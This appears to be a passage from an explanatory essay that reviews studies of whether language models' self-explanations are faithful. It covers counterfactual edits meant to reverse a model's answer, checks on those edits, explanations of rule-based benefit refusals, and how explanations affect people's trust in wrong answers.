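When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but its changes were larger than needed, by 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of cases where it had to raise a cheaper house above $1.5 million, it set the size and the numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms to the maximum. This shows that o3 predicts high prices for very large houses, but not how large a house must be for the prediction to change.

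When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models often made changes that were too small. Across the seven models, the share of edits that did so on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest successful change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

When o3 had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, it was right every time, so the failures weren't simply due to models being bad at measuring distances. The researchers also reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning suggests another cause. In the 30 examples the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. But telling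 it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

### Checking the model's answer

A user or their software can check a counterfactual as Madsen and colleagues did, by giving the edited case to the model in a new session. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues turned this check into a method in *Mind the Gap: From Plausible to Valid Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2025). They had models with 1 to 70 billion parameters explain their answers on three classification tasks. When asked which words had mattered, the models mostly picked the words that people would pick, but these did not fully match what had driven their decisions. The models' counterfactuals also often failed to change the answer. The researchers solved this by having the model write several varied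 candidates and keeping only those that passed the check.

A few attempts can be enough. If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five would work is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 92%.

In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake and so need more tries. The method was still 16 times faster on average than calculating the features' contributions with SHAP.

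*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an example. Llama 3 8B classified a film review as negative because the promising hints in the film were "only hints". The model's edit changed this to "more than just hints". If the model then classifies the edited review as positive, the user has learned something true about how it classifies reviews, whether or not the edit came from self-knowledge. Checking the new classification makes the method reliable, but it doesn't show that a smaller edit would have failed.

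*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer reverses. It covered ten Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that reversed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, it was 4% for the smallest Llama and 89% for the largest. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but they tested no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters.

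The wording of the request also affected the results. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only words from that list. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, 60% of these changes fell on passages that people had marked as evidence, compared with 43% when the model edited without a list. The edits made with a list were also smaller, but they reversed the model's answer only 82% of the time, compared with 92% without one. Listing the words first therefore made the explanations look more like a person's reasons but made them less accurate about what would change the model's answer.

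Asking a model to list reasons first can produce an explanation that looks better but is less faithful, though it doesn't always. Kalyvas and colleagues found that, compared with asking for the edit directly, it lowered the success rate in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and task and raised it in the other 11. The 9 include the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. The paper concludes that asking for a list first lowers faithfulness, but its results are more mixed than that.

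### A true reason can give bad advice

Counterfactuals matter most to someone whose request was refused and who wants to know what to do next. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of such refusals. Fixed rules made each decision and a language model only explained it, so the model was not explaining its own choices. Because the rules were fixed, a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse the decision.

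In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B explained that the family was turned down because its assets exceeded $100,000. This is true and cites the correct regulation, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. The same problem arises with the lender who rejects anyone with a low income or heavy debts.

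Arunkumar asks whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision, without the person having to request something different. When several independent reasons apply, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each of them:

C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R,

where C is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites. In the housing case, C contains only the family's assets, which removes one reason and leaves the other. The study covered seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. In six of them, when two or more reasons applied, fixing any single one left the person with a refusal at least 95% of the time. In the seventh, the reasons had a fact in common, so citing any one of them was enough.

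Twenty models explained refusals of this kind. Explanations from five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed the test 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models with 8 billion to 21 billion parameters. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when four or more reasons applied. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct predicted which explanations would fail no better than chance.

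Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rates of all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time, by 14 to 61 points. Asking what the person should change worked less well, making almost no difference to the pass rate in a test of three small models. When a program applied exactly the changes these models suggested, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval under the rules.

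The same three models passed about 95% of the time when the prompt gave them a complete list of reasons. An agency with written rules can produce such a list, but someone asking why an assistant chose one article over another usually can't, because the assistant has no rulebook to derive it from. They can ask the assistant for all its reasons instead of the main one, but would still have to test whether the list is complete.

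### Explanations and trust in wrong answers

People also use explanations to decide whether to trust the answer itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it came with links to sources. They call the supporting details an explanation but don't assume that these show how the model reached its answer.

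Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers, though they increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did. A link lets the reader check the answer against a source the model didn't write, which is useful even if the model didn't get its answer there.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding is less certain because the researchers did not insert the contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain them, and those three may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that some people read explanations critically when there is a visible flaw, though an explanation that leaves out the publisher's name may not have one.

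The study used questions with right answers, so it doesn't directly show how people respond to a model's reasons for choosing an article or a product. But explanations and sources each made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. After a recommendation, a user could follow up by repeating the request without the publisher's name, which would help show whether the name affected the choice.
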